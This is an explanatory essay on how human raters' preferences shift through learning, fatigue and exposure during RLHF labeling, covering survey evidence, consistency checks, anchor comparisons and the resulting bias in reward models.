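In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more just from seeing it repeatedly. One explanation is that people are wary of new things and relax when nothing bad happens. Another is that familiar things take less effort to process, which feels pleasant. Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, reviewed 20 years of experiments and found that the size of the effect depends on, among other things, the type and complexity of the item, how long people see it and the largest number of times it appears.

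In *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) estimated 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises with repetition and then falls. This pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard, and for exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute. Reading a long answer can take more than a minute, so raters could reach the point where liking falls. But experiments on mere exposure usually repeat the same picture or word, whereas a rater meets the same habits, such as an opening compliment or a closing offer of help, in many different texts. Developers therefore can't use the pooled curves to work out how many answers a rater can read before such habits become annoying.

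Some experiments find that repeated exposure has no effect on liking. In one described in the magazine The Psychologist, participants viewed 24 faces, some more often than others, and a few minutes later rated how much they would like each person. The faces they had seen more often did not get higher ratings.

Both meta-analyses predate chatbots, so neither covers the style of AI outputs. The rising share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena could reflect growing weariness with a common style or higher expectations among people who had tried better models. A developer could test the effect of familiarity by having some raters read 100 answers from one model while others read a mixture from several models, then asking both groups to compare the first model's answers with another's.

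### Taste change and scale change

Suppose a rater scores answers that cite sources 0.4 above similar answers that don't. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they pick the sourced answer 60% of the time. Later in the campaign they pick it 69% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.8. The rater may have come to value sources more relative to other features, which is a taste change. Or they may value everything as before but choose more consistently, which is a scale change. An extra term in the formula, λ, represents consistency:

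P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(r(A) − r(B))))

With λ at 0, the rater flips a coin. Doubling λ from 1 to 2 has the same effect on every choice as doubling every score gap. As Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, explain, a single set of choices can't separate λ from the scores, so researchers usually set it to 1. What they can estimate is whether λ differs between two stages, provided the choices involve more than one feature. Suppose the same rater also scores short answers 0.2 above long ones:

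| What the two answers differ in | Share choosing the preferred answer, early | Late, if consistency doubled | Late, if only the value of sources doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources (gap of 0.4) | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Length (gap of 0.2) | 55% | 60% | 55% |

The sourced answers alone can't show what happened, but the short ones can. The marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere turned this idea into a statistical test in 1993. Applied to early and late labels, it requires fitting three models:

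1. one in which early and late labels each have their own weights for sources, length and so on;
2. one in which both stages have the same weights, but λ can differ;
3. one in which both the weights and λ are the same.

If separate weights fit significantly better than shared weights with a free λ, tastes have changed. If they don't, the analyst compares the second model with the third to see whether consistency has changed.

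For example, suppose there are three features, and the log-likelihood is −1,250 with separate weights, −1,251 with shared weights and a free λ, and −1,258 with shared weights and a fixed λ. The test statistic is twice the difference between two log-likelihoods. Comparing separate with shared weights gives 2, which is below the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two extra parameters, so there is no sign of a taste change. Comparing a free with a fixed λ gives 14, which is above the threshold of 3.84 for one extra parameter, so consistency has changed.

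If a rater came to care twice as much about every feature, the test would show a scale change, because both changes predict the same choices. The test is also only approximate when each rater contributes many choices, since the basic version treats all choices as independent. If tastes have changed, a single λ no longer describes the difference between the stages.

After a pure scale change, early and late labels point toward the same scores, and the more consistent labels carry more information. After a taste change, they point toward different scores, so the developer has to choose between the early and late labels or use a model whose weights vary over time.

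### Learning and fatigue in repeated-choice surveys

Economists have looked for both kinds of change in stated-choice experiments, surveys that ask people to choose repeatedly between described options, such as a fast, expensive train and a slow, cheap one. The statistical models they use are closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. Much of the worry about fatigue in this field goes back to a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which respondents' consistency fell significantly over as many as 16 choices.

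Daly later helped check whether that result was typical. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, reanalyzed five surveys of travel choices from several countries, with about 7,200 people making 8 to 16 choices each. Each person saw the questions in a random order, so hard questions weren't concentrated at the end. Consistency varied from one question to the next, but it showed no clear downward trend in any of the surveys. Allowing for this variation made almost no difference to estimates such as how much people would pay to save an hour.

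Changes in taste were easier to find. Some groups became more sensitive to cost, tolls or travel time as the survey went on. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning what they really wanted, as Plott's theory predicts. But people could also have become more sensitive to price because they were settling on an easy rule for choosing.

In a Danish survey, non-commuters leaned so strongly toward the option on the left in the first choice they made that travel time had no significant effect. The lean shrank quickly afterward. A position effect may therefore be largest in a rater's first few comparisons, which is another reason to discard them.

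Carlsson, Raun Mørkbak and Bøye Olsen (2010), in *The first time is the hardest*, also traced most of the change to the beginning. They asked people to choose between chicken fillets 16 times, with the last eight choices repeating the first eight. People chose more consistently the second time, and were willing to pay significantly more for two of the four features. But the very first choice was much noisier than the others, and when the researchers left it out, the differences in willingness to pay were no longer significant. They concluded that people had learned how the task worked rather than what they wanted. They found no sign of fatigue.

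*Learning and Satisficing* (2015), a larger analysis of health surveys, also found that people get used to the task quickly. It pooled six studies with 22,225 respondents and random question orders. People answered faster over the first three tasks, then their speed leveled off. In paired comparisons, later answers were as precise as early ones. In the other format, time trade-off, people say how many years in good health would be worth as much as a longer life in poor health, and they increasingly rounded their answers to whole years or multiples of five. Raters who give scores out of 100 may do the same, so a growing share of multiples of ten is a reason to suspect that they have stopped making fine distinctions.

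Three tasks may be too few for harder material. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) reports a study in which students labeled tweets about a presidential debate. Labeling times fell over roughly the first 25 tweets, and there were indirect signs that the early labels were less reliable, but with only 44 students the evidence is weak. Developers can use a similar leveling-off in speed to decide when to end practice, as long as they also check quality, because raters also speed up when they start to skim.

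### Why the findings conflict

Other surveys do find fatigue. In several covered by Hess and colleagues' review, consistency rose over the first six to nine choices and then fell, and one with 96 choices showed the same pattern. In another, answers got worse over time among online respondents but not among mail respondents. Raters normally work online, so the reassuring average may not apply to them.

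Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and fatigue effects revisited*, trace part of the conflict to differences between people. They show that the apparent size of learning and fatigue effects depends on whether the model allows people to differ in their tastes and consistency. For example, suppose every rater starts out with a gap of 0.4 in favor of warm answers and picks them 60% of the time. Later, half the raters have a gap of 1.4 and pick warm answers 80% of the time, and the other half have a gap of −0.6 and pick them 35% of the time. The overall share is now 58%. A model with one set of tastes for everyone would estimate a slight loss of consistency, which an analyst might attribute to fatigue, although every rater's preference has grown stronger.

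A minority of people can also tire even when the average shows no fatigue. Campbell and colleagues studied choices about protecting rare fish in an Irish lake and its rivers, using a model that groups people by how their answers changed between the early, middle and late questions. About two thirds kept the same tastes and were equally consistent throughout. Most of the rest seemed to learn at the beginning and tire toward the end. These shares are estimates, because the model assigns people to groups by probability, but they suggest that a single session length won't suit everyone.

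### When more questions predict less

Answers can stay consistent and still become worse predictors of what people do elsewhere. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, argue that with each extra question, researchers learn more about a person's preferences, but the person also gets better at finding shortcuts that suit the questionnaire. If people don't use those shortcuts when they save or shop, extra answers may make the estimate more precise but less useful.

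In one study, 300 people made 32 choices between a small payment soon and a larger one later. Participants had to open boxes on the screen with the mouse to see the amounts and delays, so the researchers could track what they looked at. They opened 8.9 boxes on average for the first choice and 4.9 for the last. They also moved from considering each offer as a whole toward comparing the two offers on a single feature.

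The shortcut depended partly on whether participants saw the same delays in days or in hours. In the first half of the study, comparisons of the delays increased more among people who saw hours, and comparisons of the amounts increased more among people who saw days. Choices did not become more or less patient overall, perhaps because people adapted in different ways. Those who increasingly compared the amounts became more willing to wait for the larger payment (a correlation of 0.31).

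Three further studies tested whether more answers improved predictions. In two of them, people answered 20 questions about payments, and Li and colleagues estimated each person's patience after each answer. In the third, 70 people made 20 choices between laptops while a camera tracked their eyes. The share of the information they looked at fell from 77% to 61%, and they concentrated on fewer features.

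| What the answers had to predict | People | Questions after which predictions stopped improving | Effect of further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in a different set of payment questions | 1,308 | 7 or 9, depending on the measure of patience | Significantly worse predictions |
| Self-reported habits, such as smoking and flossing | 1,308 | 6 | No significant change |
| Credit scores | 417 | 7 | No significant change |
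| A choice between six laptops | 70 | 6 if that choice came last, 3 if it came first | Significantly worse predictions |

The evidence that extra questions do harm is stronger for other survey choices than for life outside the survey. For habits and credit scores, the extra questions were a waste of time but didn't clearly hurt. (The figures for these two rows use the main measure of patience.)

Both declines could also have causes other than shortcuts. In the payment studies, software chose each question based on the person's previous answers, so the later questions were harder. In the laptop study, everyone saw the questions in the same order, so the particular questions that appeared late could explain some of the decline. Changes in where people looked statistically accounted for only part of that decline.

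### From twenty questions to thousands of comparisons

Seven comparisons would be a poor limit for raters. Li and colleagues wanted to predict each person's own choices, and the options within each set of questions always had the same few features. But a reward model learns from many raters' labels on many topics. A rater's eighth comparison may cover a topic that the first seven didn't, and so add information that an eighth question about laptops would not.

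Variety also makes some shortcuts harder, because a rater can't judge a poem, a tax question and a piece of code by one number in the same place on the screen. But other shortcuts work on nearly any topic, such as favoring the answer that is longer, has headings or sounds more confident. A rater who relied on these more and more would give consistent labels, and the reward model would learn to overvalue surface features. The finding that people looked at less information with practice therefore matters more for labeling than the exact number of questions.

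Whether such adaptation does harm depends on what the labels should predict. Choosing between two answers already differs from ordinary use, and long practice at it may widen the difference. But heavy users also adapt. Li and colleagues give the example of a shopper who adopts a rule of buying organic food whenever it costs less than 50% extra, and suggest that later answers might predict such routine choices better.

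A developer can test whether early or late labels better predict new users' choices by training one reward model on all raters' first 50 comparisons and another on their comparisons 151 to 200. Both sets should have the same raters, number of labels and mix of prompts. Otherwise, a difference between the models could come from the amount of data, the topics or some raters leaving early.

Li and colleagues also suggest breaks, filler questions and changes of format to slow adaptation, though they didn't test them. Changing the format can itself affect the labels, as in the hate speech experiment, where the layout of the questions alone changed how many tweets raters called hateful. A developer who varies the format should assign the versions at random and record which version each label came from.

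### Individual raters over a session

The surveys mostly stop at about 20 choices. In *Polarization of Tastes*, Gajderowicz and Grotkowska asked each person to make 144 choices about jobs. They point out that it isn't clear whether to trust the early choices or the later ones, which people make with more thought but perhaps less energy. Labels with known answers avoid part of this problem, because researchers can see when a rater starts making mistakes.

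CIFAR-10H is a public dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 pictures into ten categories. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared each worker's first 100 answers with the last 100. Average accuracy was 94.9%, and accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for only 18 workers (0.7%). If every worker had a steady accuracy of about 95%, chance would produce roughly one such drop, so most of the 18 probably did change, though chance produces larger swings among less accurate workers.

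Their accuracy fell in different ways. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures, then got much worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for about 20 pictures, then recovered completely. A third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Half of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, so a developer relying only on those checks would have kept all their labels.

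Sudden failures were rare, but the task was short and easy. Reading two long answers takes far more effort than recognizing a truck. When there is no correct answer to compare a rater's taste with, a rater who suddenly starts choosing at random can look like one with unusual taste.

Evidence from radiology suggests larger effects in demanding work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also describe an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts needed more changes from senior staff as the day went on. The drafts improved somewhat after the midday break, but less so toward the end of the week. This pattern is a reason to schedule breaks and to limit working days as well as single sessions, although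 the amount of rewriting isn't a direct measure of accuracy.

### Many raters doing little or few doing much

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 comparisons and wants to know how often people prefer the shorter of two answers. Raters differ in how often they choose the shorter one, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If 50 raters make 200 comparisons each, chance differences in who is hired typically shift the average by 10/√50, or 1.4 points. With 500 raters making 20 each, the shift is only 0.45 points. Random variation in the 10,000 individual choices contributes an error of about 0.5 points in both cases. The typical total error is about 1.5 points with 50 raters and 0.7 points with 500.

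Using more raters also limits the damage any one of them can do. A rater who answers at random supplies 2% of the labels in the smaller group and 0.2% in the larger one. The worker whose labeling got worse after 120 pictures would have finished a 20-picture session before that happened.

The larger group takes more hours of work, because every rater has to learn the task. If reading the guidelines takes half an hour, each comparison takes two minutes, and the developer discards each rater's first five comparisons, the campaign needs about 370 hours with 50 raters and 670 with 500. With a practice phase of 25 items instead, as in the tweet study, the totals would be about 400 and 1,000 hours. In the group of 500, twenty comparisons per person are also too few to show whether a particular rater is consistent or changing.

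The choice also depends on what the labels are for. Having many raters each label a little is better for learning what ordinary users like, since none of them has time to become an expert reader of chatbot answers. For checking facts or applying detailed guidelines, a smaller, experienced group is better, and test questions with known answers can reveal a decline in the quality of their work.

In a campaign that lasts for months, the developer can replace some of the raters at regular intervals. If new raters replace a fifth of the group each month, every month includes people with different amounts of experience, and the developer can compare new and experienced raters on the same outputs. Replacing everyone at once would make it impossible to tell whether a change in the labels came from the new people or the new outputs.

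Neither the surveys nor CIFAR-10H gives a maximum session length for long comparisons, so developers have to find their own. They can randomly assign raters to sessions of 25, 50 or 100 comparisons and end every session with pairs from the same set. Raters shouldn't choose the length themselves, because if tired raters can leave early, the labels at the end of the longest sessions will come only from people who tire slowly, and long sessions will look safer than they are.

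## Measuring instability and drift during collection

A sensible session length limits how much raters change, but developers still have to detect the change that remains. Ordinary labels can't distinguish it from a change in the answers being compared. If short answers won 45% of comparisons in March and 55% in May, raters may have come to like long answers less, or the newer model may write better short ones. To find out, developers have to mix checks in with the ordinary comparisons.

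### Five checks

| Check | How it works | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated item | The same rater judges the same pair again | How much the rater's answers vary | Memory makes raters look more consistent |
| Reworded item | The rater judges an equivalent question or prompt in other words | Sensitivity to wording | The two versions may differ in meaning |
| Swapped positions | The rater sees the same pair with left and right exchanged | Position effect | Ordinary changes of mind look the same |
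| Anchor comparison | Every batch includes pairs from a fixed source | Rater drift | Changes in opposite directions cancel out |
| Fresh raters | New people judge pairs that experienced raters have judged | Effects of experience | The new people may differ in other ways |

If every rater flips a coin, repeats will match only half the time, but each anchor answer will win about 50% of the time in every batch, so the anchors will show no drift. Now suppose all the raters slowly come to prefer short answers. Most repeats a day apart will still match, but the anchors will show a large shift after three months.

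Measuring the effect of position requires ordinary repeats as well as swapped pairs. If a rater gives the same answer to 80% of ordinary repeats and 72% of swapped ones, position accounts for about 8 points. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, then scored some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Because the repeated pairs were also reversed, we can't tell whether the order or ordinary variation changed the other scores.

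Writing equivalent versions of a question takes care. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a rewording of "Is this response helpful?", but they reject adding "and complete" to "Is this response accurate?". Raters may not notice that a rewording affects them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which raters confirmed that paraphrased guidelines described the same task, yet their agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

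Attention checks (questions with an obvious answer) are a poor substitute for any of these. In the similarity study, raters gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 checks, yet about a quarter of their repeated scores changed. In the picture-sorting data that Mou and colleagues studied, a worker whose accuracy gradually declined got 8 of 10 attention checks right and passed.

### Why exact repeats overstate consistency

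Raters may repeat their first answer because they remember it, want to look consistent, or like an output more after choosing it. Even a little memory can mislead a developer. A rater who picks A with probability 0.7 each time gives the same answer twice 58% of the time. If the rater remembers and copies 30% of the earlier answers, the match rate rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.58, or 71%. A developer who didn't know about the copying would infer that the rater picks A about 82% of the time.

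Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. Twenty comparisons of long answers may take only 40 minutes, so waiting for another session is much safer. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the cost.

They also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify raters to review but not enough to justify excluding them. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true match rate is 75% will usually match on 11 to 19 of them, and a rater who chooses by coin flip will usually match on 6 to 14.

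Researchers rarely report such checks. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. Fifteen of these didn't give enough information to work out the delay between labels, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Two studies compared different delays, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, raters became less consistent as the delay grew, possibly because they had forgotten their earlier answers or because their judgments had changed.

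A developer can partly separate these explanations by asking raters, after a repeat, whether they recognized the pair. If raters repeat their earlier choice on unrecognized pairs as often after a month as after a day, fading memory is the more likely cause. The question reveals that pairs repeat, so it belongs in the last session.

### How often raters agree with themselves

In Abercrombie and colleagues' own experiment, 16 crowd workers labeled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labeled the same items again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.2% of the time overall, from 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for a task about whether phrases refer to anything. Different workers agreed 66.7% of the time, so workers contradicted themselves only somewhat less often than they contradicted each other. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier raters disagreed, so agreement would probably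 be higher on ordinary items.

Researchers hoped to explain why labels vary by comparing how often raters agree with each other and with their own earlier labels. If raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, the question may be a matter of taste. If they also disagree with themselves, it may be ambiguous or badly explained. To test this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. They often disagreed about where items belonged, and their categories didn't predict either kind of agreement. Developers can use the comparison to decide which items to examine, but it doesn't show why the labels vary.

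The evidence closest to RLHF comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people who had compared pairs of AI responses judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Raters choosing between only two options would match that often if they picked their usual answer 80% of the time, but these participants could also call the responses about the same. With so few comparisons, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Choices marked "slightly better" were not very consistent, so the researchers tested models only on those marked "much better".

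Hidden repeats can also miss a change because of when they appear. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, 40 early items from each of two batches reappeared later in the same batch under new identifiers. One annotator kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away, so the repeats showed no clear drift.

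Yet the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels had nearly doubled between the batches. The repeats couldn't detect this because no item was repeated across batches. Even if some had been, a rise from 5.6% to 10.0% would produce a net change of only three or four in 80 labels. The other annotator found 11.5% of the phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set labeled later. The increase could reflect growing irritation with such phrases, but the later set also came from different papers. Including some of the same items in both sets would have helped distinguish these explanations.

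### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful prompts are. Neither dataset has planned repeats, so the researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

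Some of these differences were reasonable. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses, and a person can fairly score different responses differently. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. It was 54.9% in a robustness check on 43,933 pairs with the same similarity threshold. The rate was nearly the same for loosely similar prompts (54.0%) and identical ones (54.8%), which is odd for a measure of self-contradiction. PRISM participants often score several models' answers to one prompt, so many of these pairs probably contain different answers.

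The PluriHarms figure comes from about 100 people's ratings of just seven pairs of prompts. For four of the pairs, which supplied 392 of the 673 cases, the researchers themselves expected different scores. One of those pairs asked how to gain the trust of children under 12 and of teenagers aged 14 to 16. The other three pairs, which they considered equivalent, are better evidence:

| What both prompts asked for | Average harm score, each wording | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
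|---|---|---|
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

On the reactor prompts, changing the wording moved the average by 15 points, so collecting more labels would not remove the effect. Individuals varied almost as much on the app prompts, but their changes mostly canceled out, so more raters would give a good average. The low figure for Goldman Sachs may partly reflect the scale, because people who score both prompts near 0 have little room to differ. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

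### The 44 repeated cases

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, response and model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An accurate answer about geocaching scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | Cookbook advice, given to someone who wanted a story, scored 100 and 50 |
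| Measurement artifact, such as misreading | 4 (9%) | A response that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of cases the researchers selected because the scores differed, so it doesn't mean most PRISM labels are non-attitudes. They say the analysis can't give a base rate.

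The categories also rest on judgment. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, went into the non-attitude group. The researchers cite the close match between content and category as support for their scheme, but that match follows partly from how they sorted the cases. An unstable score on a greeting could have other explanations, such as a contrast effect, in which a person scores the greeting high beside a worse reply from another model and low beside a better one.

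### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistent raters affect majority judgments of harm. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

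Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively.

But the ratio compares scores on different prompts, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the rater is inconsistent. A rater who never changes their mind and gives five self-harm prompts 100 each has a ratio of zero. An equally stable rater who gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a much higher ratio, but may just be distinguishing more carefully between the prompts. Strict raters also have less room to vary because the scale stops at 100. This could produce at least part of the correlation, and dividing by each rater's overall variance doesn't fully correct for it.

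The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure may also include verdicts that flipped when the more consistent raters were removed. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. The total is 28 of the dataset's 150 prompts, or roughly 18.6%. If the reported figure is this sum, removing the inconsistent half changed 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

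Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some close verdicts, so the effect of removing inconsistent raters should be compared with that of removing raters at random. It is also unclear whether the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters improves a reward model. If the raters are supposed to represent the public, removing the more permissive half would be hard to defend.

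They also found that the ratio varied far more between themes than between raters, and that demographic, political and psychological measures predicted almost none of the variation. This suggests that developers should look for problematic topics and questions before they try to screen out raters, though the same caution about the ratio applies.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that a statistical model could absorb the inconsistency by adding terms for unreliable raters and items. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different failures need different remedies, since a non-attitude should be excluded and a constructed preference calls for a better question. This is convincing because a developer can't tell from a noise term which remedy to use. They also argue that noise models handle a permissive bias badly, but that claim depends on the doubtful ratio.

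Another objection is that errors average out over many labels. The paper answers that errors tied to wording don't, and the reactor prompts support this. Its argument about inattention is less convincing. It points out that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, but the picture-sorting worker who passed with 8 of 10 shows that passing doesn't guarantee steady accuracy.

They argue that even a small set of repeats is informative, and estimate that light checks add 5% to 10% to the budget and full validation adds at least 50%. They agree that nobody knows the minimum amount of checking needed to improve the data noticeably, or how common these problems are across preference datasets.

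### Anchor comparisons at OpenAI

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested for drift across a whole group of raters. The OpenAI team hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and worried that the raters' criteria might gradually shift. In most batches, they therefore included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and summaries the posters had written themselves. A change in how often raters chose the posters' summaries would probably mean that their preferences had changed. That rate "stayed relatively constant, within noise".

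The design largely avoids the memory problem, because raters can judge new pairs from the same two sources. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The paper gives no figures for individual batches, so readers can't tell how large a shift the researchers would have attributed to noise. The baseline model also went through four versions. If a better baseline replaced a worse one while raters became stricter, the share could have stayed level despite real drift.

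The team also gave its raters feedback, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. This close supervision probably kept raters near the researchers' own standard, as intended, but raters with less supervision might drift more.

Each rater also answered some questions from a shared pool, which measured agreement between raters. Measuring agreement can't replace anchors, because raters who all drift in the same direction will still agree. Discussion can also raise agreement. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed.

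An anchor can reveal only changes in preference that affect the choice between its two sources. If raters come to dislike jokes and neither source contains any, the share won't change. Developers should use several sets of anchors, such as short answers against long ones and cautious answers against complete ones, and report the results for each set separately.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) recommends having raters relabel a small fixed set at the start of each batch, and reporting agreement for each batch because an overall figure can hide poor final batches. Raters are freshest at the start, so spreading the repeated items through the batch would also help developers detect fatigue. The paper also suggests an alert when raters give the same label several times in a row, for example when their average run is longer than 1.8 labels. That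 threshold would not suit two-way comparisons, because when sides are assigned at random, runs of left or right choices average 2 by chance.

### How many anchors are enough

The number of anchors determines the smallest shift a developer can expect to detect. To compare the share choosing one answer in two batches, each batch needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

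Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two batches. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test would detect a real shift of this size four times out of five.

To detect a shift from 60% to 65%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.05², or about 1,470 independent anchor comparisons per batch. At two minutes each, that is 49 hours of work. Detecting a shift from 60% to 70% takes only about 350. Comparing a new batch with a large pool of earlier ones would take roughly half as many new anchors, provided the earlier batches showed no drift.

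Stiennon and colleagues collected 12,779 comparisons between human summaries and their second baseline, and 1,335 between human summaries and their final 1.3-billion-parameter baseline. If each set had been spread evenly over five batches, they could have reliably detected shifts between two batches of about 4 percentage points or more in the first set, but only shifts of about 12 points or more in the second.

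Answers from the same rater aren't independent, so the developer often needs more answers than a calculation that assumes independence would give. If 49 raters each judge 30 anchors, and answers from the same rater correlate at 0.05, the 1,470 answers carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. Having the same raters judge anchors in both batches helps, because the developer can compare each rater's answers with their earlier ones.

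Checking every batch also produces false alarms. With 20 separate tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Who Drifted* (2026), which monitors AI judges, uses a test designed for continuous checking. It inserts items with fixed human labels at regular intervals, and since those items never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. A developer could use this kind of test with human raters, but should draw fresh pairs from a fixed source so that the raters don't recognize them.

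### Separating experience, time and the model

An anchor shift shows that judgments changed, but not why. During Stiennon and colleagues' project, raters gained practice while new people joined and the team trained new models. If a company hires everyone in week 1, then by week 8 every rater has eight weeks of experience and judges outputs from a newer model. The company can't use ordinary labels to separate the effect of experience from the effect of the newer model, because the two always change together.

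Hiring raters at different times separates experience from the calendar, and reusing old outputs separates both from the model. Suppose the developer stores pairs of short and long answers in week 1 and shows them again in week 8:

| Raters | Week | Outputs | Share choosing the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | Old | 40% |
| The same raters, now experienced | 8 | Old | 55% |
| Newly hired | 8 | Old | 45% |
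| Experienced | 8 | New | 65% |

The experienced raters now choose the short answer 15 points more often on the old outputs. New raters in week 8 chose it 5 points more often than new raters in week 1, so about 5 of the 15 points come from something that changed between those weeks. That could be the guidelines, the pay or the working conditions that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes to audit. The other 10 points come from experience, which includes practice and fatigue. The additional 10 points on the new outputs come from the model, whose short answers may have improved.

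This calculation assumes that the two groups of new raters are alike. The best way to ensure that is to recruit everyone at once and randomly assign them to start in week 1 or week 8. The developer should also base the week 1 figure only on raters who are still working in week 8. Otherwise, if people who liked long answers left, the result would look like a change of taste. Each group also needs enough anchors. Detecting the 5-point difference between the groups of new raters would take about 1,500 independent judgments from each, so with only a handful of new raters, the developer could detect only large effects.

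A new model can also change raters' standards. The study of annoying phrases cites research by Levari and colleagues, who found that people widen a category when examples of it become rare, even when they are warned or given incentives not to. As a model makes fewer serious errors, raters may start to treat small slips as serious, even in old outputs. To test for this, a developer can randomly assign some raters to keep judging mostly old outputs for several weeks while the rest move on to new ones. If both groups shift equally on the anchors, the likely cause is practice, fatigue or the passage of time. If only the second group shifts, the new outputs have changed that group's standards.

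## How unstable preferences distort the reward model

Anchor comparisons can reveal that raters have changed, but the labels from before and after the change usually end up in the same training set. A reward model fitted to all of them learns an average of what raters preferred at different times. Sometimes that average is a weaker version of a stable preference, and sometimes it contains a bias that more labels won't remove. That bias can grow when developers train a language model on the reward model's scores.

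### Averaging over the rater's state

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk let each choice depend on the rater's state, meaning things like mood and attention under stressful working conditions. The same formulation works for anything else that changes while people label, such as practice or a bad answer they have just read. In state s, output A has the score r(A | s), and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes:

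P(A chosen over B in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A | s) − r(B | s))))

The training data don't record the rater's state, so with enough labels the reward model fits the average of the preference probabilities across states, weighted by each state's share of the labels.

Suppose a rater's gap between an accurate and an inaccurate answer is 2 when alert and 0 when tired, and half the labels come from each state. The rater picks the accurate answer 88% of the time when alert and 50% when tired, or 69% overall. The reward model fits this overall probability, so its gap is ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.80, which is less than the rater's average gap of 1.

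State effects, such as mood, act as noise if they are independent across raters and over time, and centered on a stable preference. Suppose a rater's stable preference gap between two responses is 1, and mood randomly adds or subtracts 1. The reward model would fit a gap of 0.80. If the stable gap were 0, the moods would cancel and the fitted gap would be 0. The scores would still be in the right order, and more labels would make the estimate more precise.

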